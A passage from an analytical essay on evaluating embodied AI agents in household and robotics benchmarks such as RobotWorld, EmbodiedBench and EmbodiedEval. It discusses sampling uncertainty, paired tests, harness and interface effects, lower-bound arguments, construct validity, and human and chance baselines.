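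In the setting where models can query the home before acting, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 94% of simple control tasks and 64% of tasks that schedule an automatic action, such as turning on the hall light whenever someone walks past. Scheduling is the weakest category for ten of the 13 models in the paper's table, though the paper calls it the worst bottleneck for all of them.

When given a summary of the home and asked to answer at once, Gemini 3.1 Pro reportedly scores 95.3% in simple homes and 83.8% in the complex one, while the small Qwen3.5-9B falls from 73.3% to 46.7%. The comparison is useful because it suggests that both models do worse when there are more devices to confuse, and that the weaker model loses more. But the figures are inconsistent, because Gemini's overall score in that setting is 83.5%, lower than its score in even the complex home. The 95.3% and 73.3%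 figures also exactly match the models' scores for simple control tasks, so a label may be wrong.

*SMH-Bench* generated many different small and medium homes, but the 220 complex tasks, its hardest level, all take place in the same large house. Anything unusual about that house, such as confusing room names, would affect all 220 tasks, so the result is firm for that house but much less firm for large houses in general.

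### How much could be luck?

RobotWorld publishes enough detail to answer this for Astra and Opus. Astra completed 16 of 84 tasks, or 19.0%. Suppose the 84 tasks are a random sample from a large supply of similar ones. The success rate on the whole supply could then be somewhat higher or lower than 19%, and a 95% confidence interval gives the range of rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, a common version, the Wilson interval, is

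[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

This gives 12% to 29% for Astra and 9% to 25% for Opus, which had 13 successes. Astra's score is therefore low even at the top of its range, but the 19.0% figure is not accurate to the decimal.

Even this range is somewhat too narrow. The formula assumes that each task is an independent draw, but 65 of the 84 tasks come from just six of the 20 source projects. An agent that cannot handle one project's controls can fail ten tasks for the same reason. Yang and colleagues also selected the tasks to cover different demands rather than drawing them at random, and they write that the results characterize performance on this suite, not robot use in general.

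The two intervals overlap widely, but a task-by-task comparison is more informative because the models attempted the same tasks. Astra and Opus completed the same eight tasks and failed the same 63, so those 71 tasks cannot show which model is better. On each of the other 13, only one model succeeded, Astra on eight and Opus on five. If the models were equally good, each of the 13 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 5 would occur about 58% of the time (*p* = 0.58). A split of 11 to 2 would have been fairly strong evidence of a difference, but 8 to 5 is hardly evidence at all, so RobotWorld does not establish that Astra is better than Opus.

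The same test gives a clearer result for planning. The published totals imply that Astra solved 27 tasks that Gemini 4 Argon failed, and Gemini solved 11 that Astra failed. Equally good models would produce a split that uneven only about 1.4% of the time, so Astra's lead on these 157 tasks is probably not luck. But most of the lead comes from ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science experiments, where Astra solved 12 more tasks than Gemini. Gemini solved one more of the 40 household chores than Astra, so the overall planning result doesn't show which model is better at chores.

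We can't run a paired test on the eight-task benchmark because Zhang and colleagues published only totals. In the counting column, the 15 models left after excluding the two weakest average 41%, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points. If each of the 15 had a 41% chance of getting each of 50 items right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points. That is an upper limit, because some items are easy for every model and others are hard for every model, which reduces the variation due to luck. Still, we can't rule out that most of the order in this column, including o3's first place, is noise.

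Floor effects make this worse. Doubao gave three correct button answers and another model gave none, but two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. A model with no correct answers in 60 could still have a true success rate of 5%.

### Repeated runs and small domains

Repeated runs show how much scores vary on the same tasks. Huang and colleagues ran most of the geometry, spatial reasoning and affordance cases five times for nine of their models and three times for Claude Fable 5.1. In spatial reasoning, the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 points for Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1 points for Opus. Scores on questions from a single source varied more. On 23 multiple-choice questions about videos, Fable averaged 36% with a standard deviation of 29 points, so a single run could have scored far above or below its average. Missing answers may partly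 explain this variation, as Fable submitted no valid answer in 74 of its 660 spatial reasoning attempts.

Planning, manipulation and RobotWorld were each run only once, so nobody knows how many of the successes would recur. In planning and manipulation, models have to act over many steps, and small differences can build up.

More runs would help only up to a point. Let *B* be the variance in success rate between tasks, *W* the average variance between attempts at the same task, *N* the number of tasks and *R* the number of runs. The variance of the average score is then roughly

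(*B* + *W*/*R*) / *N*.

More runs shrink only the second term. If Astra always completed the same 16 tasks and always failed the other 68, a hundred runs would give the same 19.0% as one run and leave the same uncertainty about other tasks. Reducing that uncertainty requires more tasks.

Results from small domains are unreliable. RobotWorld has four flying tasks, so each is worth 25 percentage points, as Yang and colleagues point out. Opus completed three (75%, with an interval of 30% to 95%), and Astra completed one (25%, with an interval of 5% to 70%). Opus also completed the task that Astra did, so the difference between their scores comes from two tasks.

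### Patterns found after looking

Splitting results into many columns also makes it easier to find differences that are due to chance. The 17 models in the eight-task table form 136 pairs, which gives 1,088 comparisons across the eight tasks. If all the models were equally good and someone tested every comparison at the usual 5% level, about 54 differences would look significant.

RobotWorld is a more realistic case. Besides the five domains, Yang and colleagues sort the tasks by five overlapping demands. Astra did better on tasks with a spatial goal, completing 13 of 45 to Opus's 6, and on tasks with difficult contact, such as inserting a plug, completing 6 of 41 to Opus's 1. Opus did better on balance, completing 4 of 20 to Astra's 1, and on timing, completing 4 of 7 to Astra's 2. The pattern is plausible, but it is easy to read too much into it and conclude that Astra sees better and Opus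 calculates better.

The spatial result is the strongest of these. Astra completed 13 spatial tasks and Opus completed six. Since Astra completed only eight tasks that Opus did not, either Astra alone completed seven of the spatial tasks and Opus alone completed none, or Astra alone completed eight and Opus alone completed one. The *p*-values are 0.016 in the first case and 0.039 in the second, and either would be significant if spatial goals were the only demand tested. With five demands, a common correction multiplies the *p*-value by five, which gives 0.08 or 0.20, and neither is significant. The other differences are even weaker.

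The researchers were right to assign the labels from what each task requires, without regard to which model succeeded, and to describe the resulting profiles as exploratory. A sensible next step would be to record the prediction that Astra beats Opus on spatial goals, then test both on new tasks. The arena of Huang and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that prediction, though it doesn't test it directly. Opus completed more of the arena's manipulation tasks than Astra did, and many of those tasks also require putting an object in an exact place.

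### What single items show

All of these tests depend on knowing which models solved which items. RobotWorld's appendix lists all 420 outcomes. A Stanford laboratory has published a response matrix for EmbodiedBench, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. The matrix has one row for each model and one column for each item. It covers 11 models and 969 of the 1,128 items, and 93% of its cells contain a pass or fail.

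With such a matrix, anyone can run a paired test between any two models, recalculate the average with other weights, or check whether items in the same subset tend to stand or fall together. It is also possible to estimate the difficulty of each item along with the ability of each model. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a model with ability *θ* solves an item of difficulty *b* with probability

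*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*)).

The information an item gives about a model is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), so it is greatest when *P* is near one half. We can use this to quantify the floor effect. If Gemini 2.5 Pro has a 48% chance on a counting item and a 3.3% chance on a button item, the 60 button items together give about as much information about its ability as eight counting items.

The matrix has gaps, so its averages need careful reading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the highest average, at 55%, but if another model's missing cells are mostly hard items, that model's average is too high. Eleven models are also too few to judge an item's difficulty precisely. When five or six of them pass an item, the estimate of its difficulty has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

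The published sample also includes the start of each model's reasoning, which can show where an attempt went wrong. One item asks the agent to stack a maroon cylinder and a navy one. Only Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which ranks ninth of the 11 models overall, solved it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported the same four positions and colors and planned the same order but failed, probably because of its arm movements. Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned the colors to the wrong cylinders, so it would have failed even with accurate movements. Both would count as manipulation failures in a success rate by domain.

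Another item may be too ambiguous to measure the models' ability. It asks the agent to move a strawberry to "the right receptacle of the left counter", and none of the models succeeded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet interpreted this as the left drawer, while Gemini 1.5 Pro headed for the right one. The task may just be hard, but a person might also have asked which drawer was meant.

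## How much of the score comes from the interface and the limits set on the agent?

Changing the software around a model, called the harness, can multiply the model's score by five on the same tasks. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on the longer household tasks in the RoboCasa365 simulator with four versions of a harness.

In two versions, Astra issued one robot command at a time and received three camera images after every movement. In the other two, it wrote short Python programs that could combine several commands, check the results and retry, and it received images only when a program requested them. In one version of each kind, Astra could also hand parts of the task to a VLA, a separately trained robot policy.

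| | One command at a time | Python programs |
|---|---|---|
| Without the trained policy | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| With the trained policy | 34.4% | 39.4% |

The trained policy does some of the work, so the higher scores in the bottom row are not due to Astra alone. The differences between the columns come from how Astra's decisions reach the robot and what feedback Astra receives.

Si and colleagues compared the two interfaces on 700 attempts from three benchmarks, with the trained policies available. Astra succeeded in 63.1% of attempts with single commands and 71.7% with programs. The program version succeeded where the single-command version failed in 96 attempts, and the reverse happened in 36. If the interfaces were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in a million comparisons.

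Part of this gap comes from a limit on model calls, which was 40 per attempt, or 100 on the longer household tasks. In 52 of the 96 attempts that only the program version completed, the single-command version had used up its calls. If more calls had let it complete all 52, its success rate would have been 70.6%. That is unlikely, but it shows that the effect of an interface can depend closely on the call limit.

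### What the agent sees

In EmbodiedBench, Yang and colleagues tested two models with and without camera images. The numbers are success rates in percent.

| Environment | GPT-4o, images | GPT-4o, no images | GPT-4o-mini, images | GPT-4o-mini, no images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED (household) | 56.3 | 58.0 | 24.0 | 31.3 |
| EB-Habitat (household) | 59.0 | 56.0 | 32.7 | 36.7 |
| EB-Navigation | 57.7 | 17.4 | 32.8 | 8.3 |
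| EB-Manipulation | 28.9 | 16.2 | 4.8 | 6.6 |

On household tasks, the models did about as well without images as with them, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly better without them. The text in the prompt seems to be enough for most of these tasks. The list of permitted actions names the objects, a command such as "find an apple" searches for the object, and the simulator reports in words whether an action was valid. But in navigation, where the model must move around the room in small steps, GPT-4o succeeded 70% less often without images and completed none of the long tasks.

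The one large exception among the household results is GPT-4o on the long tasks in EB-Habitat, where its score fell from 64% to 36% without images. The robot in EB-Habitat can travel only to furniture and other places that hold objects, so it may have to visit several to find what it needs. Images might save it some fruitless attempts. GPT-4o-mini scored 14% on these tasks with or without images.

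Yang and colleagues examined 60 failed household attempts by GPT-4o in EB-ALFRED and attributed only 4% of the errors to perception. In 50 of its failed manipulation attempts, perception errors made up 33%.

Visual aids can make a large difference on tasks that require precision. On the basic manipulation items, removing the boxes that the harness draws around objects lowered GPT-4o's score from 39.6% to 27.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 37.5% to 29.2%. But both models did worse when they also received images from the previous two steps, and images of 500 by 500 pixels worked better than smaller or larger ones.

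*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which wrote programs to control robot arms. Their success rates rose when they could read error messages and try again, then fell when a camera image was added at each turn. The models did best when a separate vision–language model described in words what had changed in the scene. Fu and colleagues suspect that models rarely see code and pictures of its physical results together in training.

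Newer models may use images better. When Si and colleagues stopped sending Astra images automatically after each command and let it ask for them instead, its success rate on one benchmark fell from 83.0% to 68.5%. This experiment differs from the early 2025 ablation in too many ways to prove this, but the ablation is a poor guide to how a model from late 2026 would do without its camera.

### What the agent can do, and what it hears back

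Designers also decide how much one command accomplishes. Fu and colleagues compared ready-made commands, such as one that returns a suitable grip for a named object, with the basic functions they are built from. With the basic functions, the model has to find the object's pixels, work out its position in space and plan the grip itself. Success rates rose steadily as each command handled more of these steps.

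Other kinds of support can make up for having only basic commands. In two tasks from BEHAVIOR, Fu and colleagues compared a single program, written without feedback, with a fuller harness that added repeated attempts, descriptions of the scene, a library of nine functions and several candidate programs at each turn. They ran each version 25 times per task. Success rose from 24% to 56% for picking up a radio, and from 32% to 72% for picking up a soda can. Programs written by human experts succeeded 36% and 72% of the time, respectively. However, the fuller harness can draw its candidate programs from three models, so part of the gain may come from adding models.

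Astra's score rose similarly on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tabletop tasks. In an earlier test by another team, Astra gave one target position for the robot's hand per reply and succeeded 22.5% of the time. Si and colleagues reached 51.6% using programs and the same camera images, without a trained robot policy. They point out that their version also had a tool for locating objects, a higher reasoning setting and different instructions. It still failed all 50 attempts at each of six tasks, including pressing a button a given number of times, which the best trained policy managed 96% of the time.

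The prompt and the simulator's feedback also affect scores. On 50 basic household tasks in EmbodiedBench, removing the feedback lowered GPT-4o's success rate by ten percentage points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by eight, or only five and four tasks. Removing all ten worked examples from the prompt lowered success more, from 64% for GPT-4o and 72% for Claude to around 40% for both.

Written advice can also lower scores. Si and colleagues gave Astra operating guides for a two-armed robot. Without the trained policy, the single-command version succeeded in 42.8% of attempts with the guides and 60.4% without them. The guides made little difference to the program version, which succeeded in 68.8% of attempts with them and 66.4% without. A developer who tested only the single-command version with its guides would have greatly underestimated Astra.

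When an interface requires code, an agent can also fail by writing code that doesn't run. In Huang and colleagues' arena, Qwen 3.8 Max had execution errors in 103 of its 200 rounds on CALVIN, the robot-arm benchmark with sequences of five goals. Of these, 95 were syntax errors, so the model failed nearly half its rounds because its code could not run. Those rounds reveal little about whether it understood the scene.

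Still, better code would probably not have made most attempts succeed. The ten models almost always got their code running again after an error, but they finished only three of the 65 CALVIN attempts affected (5%). Of 30 attempts that Huang and colleagues recorded as free of such errors, six finished (20%) and 24 failed. Code errors may not explain all of this difference, because the models that write better code may also be better at controlling the arm.

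### Steps, calls and tokens

A limit can end an attempt that was going well, and which limit matters depends on how the model goes about the task. Huang and colleagues allowed eight rounds and 320,000 tokens on several planning benchmarks, but 101 rounds and two million tokens on one in which the agent moves a simulated human body. In a text-based science task, DeepSeek's model spent three of its eight rounds inspecting the situation and ran out of rounds with 89 permitted steps in the environment unused. Gemini 4 Argon reached a token limit in a household task after 37.5 of the 180 minutes it was allowed, so more time would not have helped it.

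Tokens run out quickly because the harness resends earlier text and images to the model at each round. In seven long attempts that Huang and colleagues examined, at least 98% of the tokens were input. An agent can therefore do much better under the same token limit if its interface needs fewer rounds. On one of Si and colleagues' benchmarks, Astra's programs matched the final success rate of single commands using 564,000 tokens per attempt instead of 3.18 million.

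Every model failed the eight sitting tasks despite a generous limit of 101 rounds. These tasks accounted for 64% of the tokens that Astra spent on failed planning attempts.

The limits may also have differed between models. Huang and colleagues kept the original limits for each batch of manipulation tests. Qwen used 200 rounds in ten CALVIN sequences, an average of exactly 20, which would fit a limit of 20 rounds per sequence. If that was the limit, Qwen could not have finished a sequence in round 37, as DeepSeek's model did.

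In RobotWorld, Yang and colleagues (a different team from EmbodiedBench's) capped the number of events that do not move the robot, such as running a calculation or inspecting an image. On 83 of the 84 tasks, the cap was 30, 60 or 120 events. They applied the same limits to every model, but chose these three levels from records of how Astra, one of the models tested, worked.

The cap on tool calls could put Claude Opus 5.5 at a disadvantage, because it calculates more before it moves. It made a median of 15 command-line calls per task, compared with 4.5 for Astra. In a block-stacking task, both models had placed the first block and withdrawn the arm after about 270 control steps, but Opus had used 46 tool calls and Astra 23. Opus reached the cap at step 313, while Astra finished the task at step 635. Opus completed three fewer RobotWorld tasks than Astra, so the cap would account for the whole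 difference if it stopped Opus on three tasks it would otherwise have finished.

RobotWorld can also let a model write a program that reads the sensors and corrects the robot at every control step, but Yang and colleagues turned this option off for the test. Astra achieved its 19.0% success rate by sending commands directly, and the rate might be different if it could write such programs.

### The eight household tasks

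Zhang and colleagues do not report testing any changes to their harness, so its effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score of 24.53 is unknown. Results from other benchmarks suggest some likely effects.

The written list of objects and their positions probably makes the camera less important for tidying rooms, setting tables and packing bags. These tasks resemble the EmbodiedBench household tasks that GPT-4o could do without images. The jigsaw is different because a block's name, color and position may not reveal which part of the picture it shows. The list can't explain the scores on counting and selecting gifts, the two highest-scoring tasks, because the paper does not include it among their inputs. Rerunning the other six tasks without images would show how much vision contributes to their scores.

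Combined commands such as `MoveandPickUp(object)` almost certainly raise the scores, because the model does not have to steer or grip. Even with this help, scores for tidying and packing are low. Since the model can fetch any listed object with one call, these failures must have other causes, such as choosing the wrong objects, putting them in the wrong places, stopping too early or running out of time.

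Zhang and colleagues did not give the model a separate memory, which may lower its score on a long tidying task if it loses track of what it has already put away. They do not say how much of the earlier conversation stays in the prompt. More memory might not have helped much, since the models in EmbodiedBench did worse when they were also given older images.

It is also unclear whether a model can find out why a command failed. In the printed sample run, the simulator returns a new observation and a note of what the agent is holding after each action, but no action fails in the part that is printed. If models don't get this information, the scores may be several points lower than they could have been.

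### Is a score only a lower bound?

Since better support can raise a score so much, one can argue that any single result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Let *S*(*m*, *h*) be the true success rate of model *m* under harness *h*, and let *H* be the set of harnesses that we are willing to count. The model's best supported performance is then

*S*\*(*m*) = max *S*(*m*, *h*), over all *h* in *H*.

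No single harness in *H* can give a true success rate above this maximum. Astra's score of 7.5% on the longer household tasks was far below it, since programs alone raised the score to 20.0%.

The argument holds only if the checker rejects failures, since otherwise an agent that achieves nothing can still score above zero. The harness also must not contain the answer or do the part of the task that the test is supposed to measure. Adding a trained policy is fair when testing what Astra can do as the manager of a robot system, but not when testing whether Astra can guide a gripper.

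In their comparison of single commands and programs, Si and colleagues introduced a subtle leak by letting the agent read the benchmark's own success signal, so it did not have to judge whether it had finished. Household work requires that judgment, and models often get it wrong. In EmbodiedBench, 13% of GPT-4o's errors in the sampled household failures came from stopping too early. On RoboDojo, Si and colleagues withheld the signal, which makes the 51.6% a cleaner lower bound.

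Fu and colleagues' function library raises a similar question because they built it from successful programs for seven tasks, then used it on the same seven. The functions are general, but the BEHAVIOR results are more convincing because they come from tasks that did not contribute to the library.

A measured score is also only an estimate of *S*(*m*, *h*). With few items, chance can raise it above the true rate. If a developer tries 20 harnesses on the same items and reports the best result, the reported score will tend to be too high. It is safer to choose the harness on one set of tasks and measure the score on another.

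Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's eight scores are better lower bounds on its ability than others, and the overall average combines them. The 22.77 for tidying is a fairly credible lower bound, since the model earns points only by putting items where they belong. The jigsaw score of 5.05 may not be a lower bound at all, because a random arrangement could earn as much.

Even a sound lower bound does not mean the model will do at least this well in every product. The same model can get a lower score with worse instructions or a tighter limit, as Astra did with the guides.

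A more serious objection is that the argument can excuse any failure, since nobody can test every harness. It is useful only when someone names the missing support and tries adding it. This worked with Astra's programs, but some CALVIN attempts still failed after the code was fixed. Nobody has published how far low scores on the eight household tasks can rise.

### The case for a minimal common harness

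Like Zhang and colleagues, Huang and colleagues used a minimal harness that leaves the decisions to the model. Giving every model the same observations, commands and limits makes it easier to attribute differences in scores to the models. If each developer used a custom harness, the ranking might mostly reflect the quality of the developers' engineering.

Fu and colleagues go further and propose judging general-purpose robot agents mainly on basic commands. They argue that elaborate ready-made commands can hide weak reasoning because the designers have already solved the hard parts. This is a good reason to be suspicious of high scores from agents given elaborate commands, but low scores from agents limited to basic ones remain just as hard to interpret.

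A common harness is fair in a strong sense only if changing it would affect all models about equally. We can write a model's score as

*S*(*m*, *h*) = *μ* + *α*ₘ + *β*ₕ + *γ*ₘₕ,

where *μ* is the overall average, *α* is the effect of the model, *β* is the effect of the harness, and *γ* is whatever extra a particular model gains or loses under a particular harness. When *γ* is near zero, any common harness gives the same differences between models. When it is large, the choice of harness favors some of them.

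EmbodiedBench provides a small test of the interface's effect by comparing GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with and without images. GPT-4o's lead in navigation was 25 percentage points with images and nine without. Its lead also shrank in the other three environments, but it stayed ahead in all four. The interface therefore strongly affected the size of the gap between these two models but not their order.

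The ranking is less reliable when models have similar scores. On the 48 basic manipulation items, GPT-4o succeeded on 19 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 18 with boxes around objects, but without the boxes GPT-4o succeeded on 13 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 14. A difference of one item is no evidence that either model is better, but removing the boxes would still have changed which of the two a leaderboard listed first.

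Even the simplest harness isn't neutral, because it needs a command format, an image size and a limit on rounds, and these choices may suit some models better than others. RobotWorld's limits were the same for all five models, but they were based on how Astra usually behaved.

A common harness is therefore the right way to test which model does better under stated conditions, and most people should compare models this way. It cannot show the most that a model can do. Running at least two harnesses, one minimal and one with the best support that leaks no answers, would serve both purposes. For the eight household tasks, the first additions to try would be error messages and a written record of completed steps, because both are easy to add and neither does the task for the model.

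## Do the tasks measure the abilities they are named after?

A better harness might raise the eight household scores, but it would not show which abilities they measure. Zhang and colleagues list the jigsaw under "spatial intelligence", gift selection under "object understanding" and table setting under "social activity". If the tasks had different labels, readers would infer different weaknesses from the same scores.

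### What would justify a label?

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four levels of measurement: a broad idea, a precise version of that idea, a test, and the individual results. They observe that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the broad idea to the test. The eight-task benchmark does the same with spatial intelligence, which it names as a domain but does not define, so a reader cannot tell whether the term includes remembering the way to the kitchen.

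Many other benchmarks have this problem. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of concepts whose meaning is disputed. Only 53% of the benchmarks came with evidence that they measure what they are supposed to.

Tasks that measure an ability should cover its different parts, which psychologists call content validity. A test of arithmetic that contains only addition lacks it. Models that do well on one spatial task should also tend to do well on other spatial tasks (convergent validity), and this tendency should be weaker for tasks that require something else (discriminant validity). Scores should also help predict results outside the benchmark (predictive validity).

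*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) connects the pattern of scores to the latent factor model, a standard tool of psychological testing. In its simplest form, the score of model *i* on task *j*, measured from the task's average, is

*x*ᵢⱼ = *λ*ⱼ*θ*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢⱼ,

where *θ* is the hidden ability, *λ* is how strongly the task depends on it, and *ε* is everything else, including luck. If three tasks all depend strongly on the same *θ*, their scores rise and fall together. If a task's scores are mostly luck, they correlate with nothing, whatever the task is called.

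### Testing the three domains

The tasks cover little of each domain. The spatial tasks do not require the agent to judge a distance, describe a route or imagine a room from another position. The button task may not be mainly spatial, because pressing a button and watching which light or fan responds is closer to learning about cause and effect.

Gift selection is also oddly categorized. Choosing a present for a sick friend requires knowing what sick people like at least as much as it requires understanding objects. Setting a table, tidying a room and packing a suitcase are social only in that they depend on customs and other people's needs, and by that standard gift selection is social too.

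The next table shows how strongly each task's scores correlate, on average, with scores on the other tasks in its domain and with scores on tasks in the other two domains. The correlations are calculated from the published scores of the 17 models and do not appear in the paper.

| Task | Domain | Average correlation within the domain | Average correlation with other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | Object understanding | 0.79 | 0.39 |
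| Selecting gifts | Object understanding | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Building blocks | Spatial intelligence | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Jigsaw puzzle | Spatial intelligence | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| Understanding buttons | Spatial intelligence | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Setting tables | Social activity | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Tidying up rooms | Social activity | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Preparing baggage | Social activity | 0.69 | 0.45 |

The average correlation between models' scores on two tasks is 0.42 when the tasks are in the same domain and 0.36 when they are in different domains. A model's score on one task therefore predicts its scores in other domains almost as well as its scores in the same domain.

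The evidence is weakest for spatial intelligence, which covers the building blocks, button and jigsaw tasks. Building blocks scores correlate at 0.34 with button scores and at −0.04 with jigsaw scores, but at 0.58 with counting and 0.59 with packing. Button scores correlate at 0.78 with packing scores, far more than with either of the other spatial tasks. These results don't support treating the three tasks as one ability, so an average over them should not be called a measure of spatial intelligence. They also don't prove that the tasks require different abilities, because the jigsaw scores may be chance and the button scores rest on a handful of correct answers.

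The correlation for object understanding, between counting and gift selection, is much higher at 0.79, but it depends heavily on Qwen-VL-plus and Llama 3.2, which did badly on both tasks. Without these two models, it falls to 0.42, and gift selection correlates more strongly with setting tables (0.54), tidying (0.66) and packing (0.66) than with counting. The type of output cannot explain this, since gift selection and counting both end in a text answer, while the other three tasks end in actions. Choosing a gift and packing for a summer camp may draw on the same knowledge of what people need, or stronger models may just be better at both.

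Scores within the social group of tasks are the most strongly correlated, at 0.47 to 0.74. These tasks also share commands and an object list, so skill with the interface could produce these correlations.

All of these figures are rough. With 17 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.48 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, and the models are not fully independent because several come from the same developer.

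Zhang and colleagues do not test whether the domain scores predict anything else. The seating problem in the TongSIM platform paper would be a good first test, because many of the same models attempted it and it plainly requires social reasoning. If the social activity average predicts seating scores better than the other two domain averages do, the "social activity" label would have some support.

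### The Tong Test and child development

The choice of household activities goes back to *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), which proposes evaluating artificial general intelligence in a virtual world with physical objects and other people. Yujia Peng, the corresponding author of the eight-task paper, and Zhenliang Zhang worked on both papers.

The Tong Test has five dimensions of ability (vision, language, reasoning, motor skills and learning), each with five levels of difficulty. Peng and colleagues propose setting the levels by combining infant development milestones, the judgment of AI experts, and a review of how AI has developed. They add a separate scale for values because they think a general agent should find useful things to do without being told, such as noticing a cup at the edge of a table and moving it somewhere safer.

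This explains why the household benchmark includes tidying without instructions. But an agent that leaves a room untidy may be able to tidy it and just be waiting for a request. Its low score would then be weak evidence that it can't tidy.

The Tong Test also lets a single task draw on several abilities. Peng and colleagues, for example, break down cleaning a table into vision at level 2, motor skill at level 3, reasoning at level 3 and values at level 2. The eight-task benchmark puts setting a table in a single domain, so we cannot tell from the score which of these abilities the model lacked. In general, a failure reveals less about any one ability when the task combines more of them.

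Peng and colleagues argue that no fixed list of human-defined tasks can establish general intelligence, because if 100 tasks are too few, adding one more would not be enough. They want a platform that can generate endless new tasks, but accept that any actual test has to use a finite sample. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel comments in Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* that such tests are useful tools but not "definitive measurement devices", because general intelligence is not a precisely defined quantity like temperature.

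Milestones are informative about children because psychologists have observed many children and know roughly when most can do a jigsaw and what else a child who can do one can usually do. This knowledge doesn't automatically carry over to a language model, which acquires abilities in a different order. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) mentions machines that solved college-level mathematics problems but failed to add a row of ones. Failing a four-year-old's jigsaw therefore doesn't show that a model is behind a four-year-old in general.

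The jigsaw is also a different task for the model than for a child, with some of the child's difficulties removed and new ones added. A child looks at the pieces, picks one up and tries it. The model has to match each piece to part of a target image, work out where that part belongs, and write a command with the correct identifier.

### Performance and competence

Firestone borrows the distinction between competence and performance from linguistics and developmental psychology. Competence is what a system knows or is capable of internally, and performance is what it does in a given situation. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They seem to expect things to fall, but their poor hand control hides this when they handle toys. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*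 (2024) applies the same distinction to language models.

Drawing this distinction can also confirm that an ability is missing. A chimpanzee raised among English speakers does not learn to speak, but this could be due to its vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it much harder to attribute the failure to the vocal tract.

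Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between humans and machines fairer, and each would work for the household tasks.

The most obvious approach is to test people under the machine's limits. In one experiment, people saw patterns that look like noise but that image classifiers confidently label as familiar objects. When people had to choose from the labels available to the classifier, they agreed with it more often than chance would predict. For household tasks, a similar test would mean having adults do the chores by typing function calls.

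The reverse approach is to test the model under human limits. The written object list gives the model exact positions, which no child receives, so removing the list would show how well the model performs the tasks by sight.

When it makes no sense to test people and models under the same conditions, researchers can give each the version of the task that suits them. A child could do the jigsaw by hand, while the model writes down which piece goes in which square. If the model's written solution is correct but its attempt in the simulator fails, it can work out how the picture fits together but has trouble carrying out the moves.

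If the model fails all of these versions, there is strong evidence that it lacks the ability. Firestone gives an example from image recognition in which nine neural networks learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Blurry vision could not explain the failure, nor could the answer options, which were the same for both tasks. Nobody has run a comparable series of tests on the eight household tasks.

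An ability that an agent has but doesn't show is no use to someone who only wants a tidy room. The difference between lacking an ability and failing to show it matters when researchers treat a low score as evidence about intelligence, as Zhang and colleagues do in their paper.

### Human and chance baselines

A score is hard to interpret without knowing how people and random choices would score under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues report neither. Human comparisons are often missing, with only 32% of the benchmarks reviewed for *Measuring what Matters* including one.

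*EmbodiedEval* (Cheng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 models with two baselines, humans and a random agent, on 328 tasks in simulated homes and public places. The human participants had not seen the tasks before and received the same views and list of actions as the models. The random agent chose at random from the available options at each step. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, shows the score of GPT-4o, the best model, on a scale where the random agent scores 0 and humans score 100.

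| Category | Random agent | GPT-4o | Humans | GPT-4o, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about objects | 11.58% | 35.79% | 98.95% | 27.7 |
| Questions about space | 7.69% | 32.69% | 92.31% | 29.5 |
| Navigation | 3.45% | 31.03% | 96.55% | 29.6 |
| Handling objects | 0.00% | 10.11% | 97.75% | 10.3 |
| Social interaction | 2.94% | 11.76% | 100.00% | 9.1 |
| All tasks | 5.49% | 25.00% | 97.26% | 21.3 |

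GPT-4o's overall score of 25% is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 24.53 on the household tasks, but it is much easier to interpret. The tasks were possible with those controls, people with no special training did nearly all of them, and the model did clearly better than chance. The interface cannot explain most of the gap between the model and people, although people may still find it easier to make sense of a series of camera views. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the size of the gap is out of date.

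The baselines also change the comparison between categories. GPT-4o's raw score is lower on questions about space than on questions about objects. Its rescaled score is slightly higher on questions about space, because questions about objects are easier to guess and people find questions about space harder. The difference is too small to mean much, but without the baselines the paper would have seemed to show a small spatial weakness. Zhang and colleagues find a much larger gap between object understanding and spatial intelligence, and nobody knows how much of it would remain after the same correction.

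Some models in the test barely did better than the random agent. VILA-40B, an open model, succeeded in 6.4% of the 328 tasks, only three tasks more than the random agent. Partial credit can make such weak performance harder to see. The random agent never completed a task that involved handling objects, but it satisfied 6.18% of the goal conditions, more than VILA-40B did.

The jigsaw scores raise the same suspicion, because their average is almost exactly the 6.25 expected from 16 pieces in random order. But the match depends on the number of pieces, since the expected score would be 11.1 with nine pieces and 4 with 25. Zhang and colleagues could settle the question by publishing the number of pieces and scoring the puzzles' starting arrangements.

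Other tasks need different chance baselines. A sensible baseline for counting is an agent that always gives the most common answer without looking at the room. For gifts, it is a random choice, which would score 20% if there were five presents and only one was correct.

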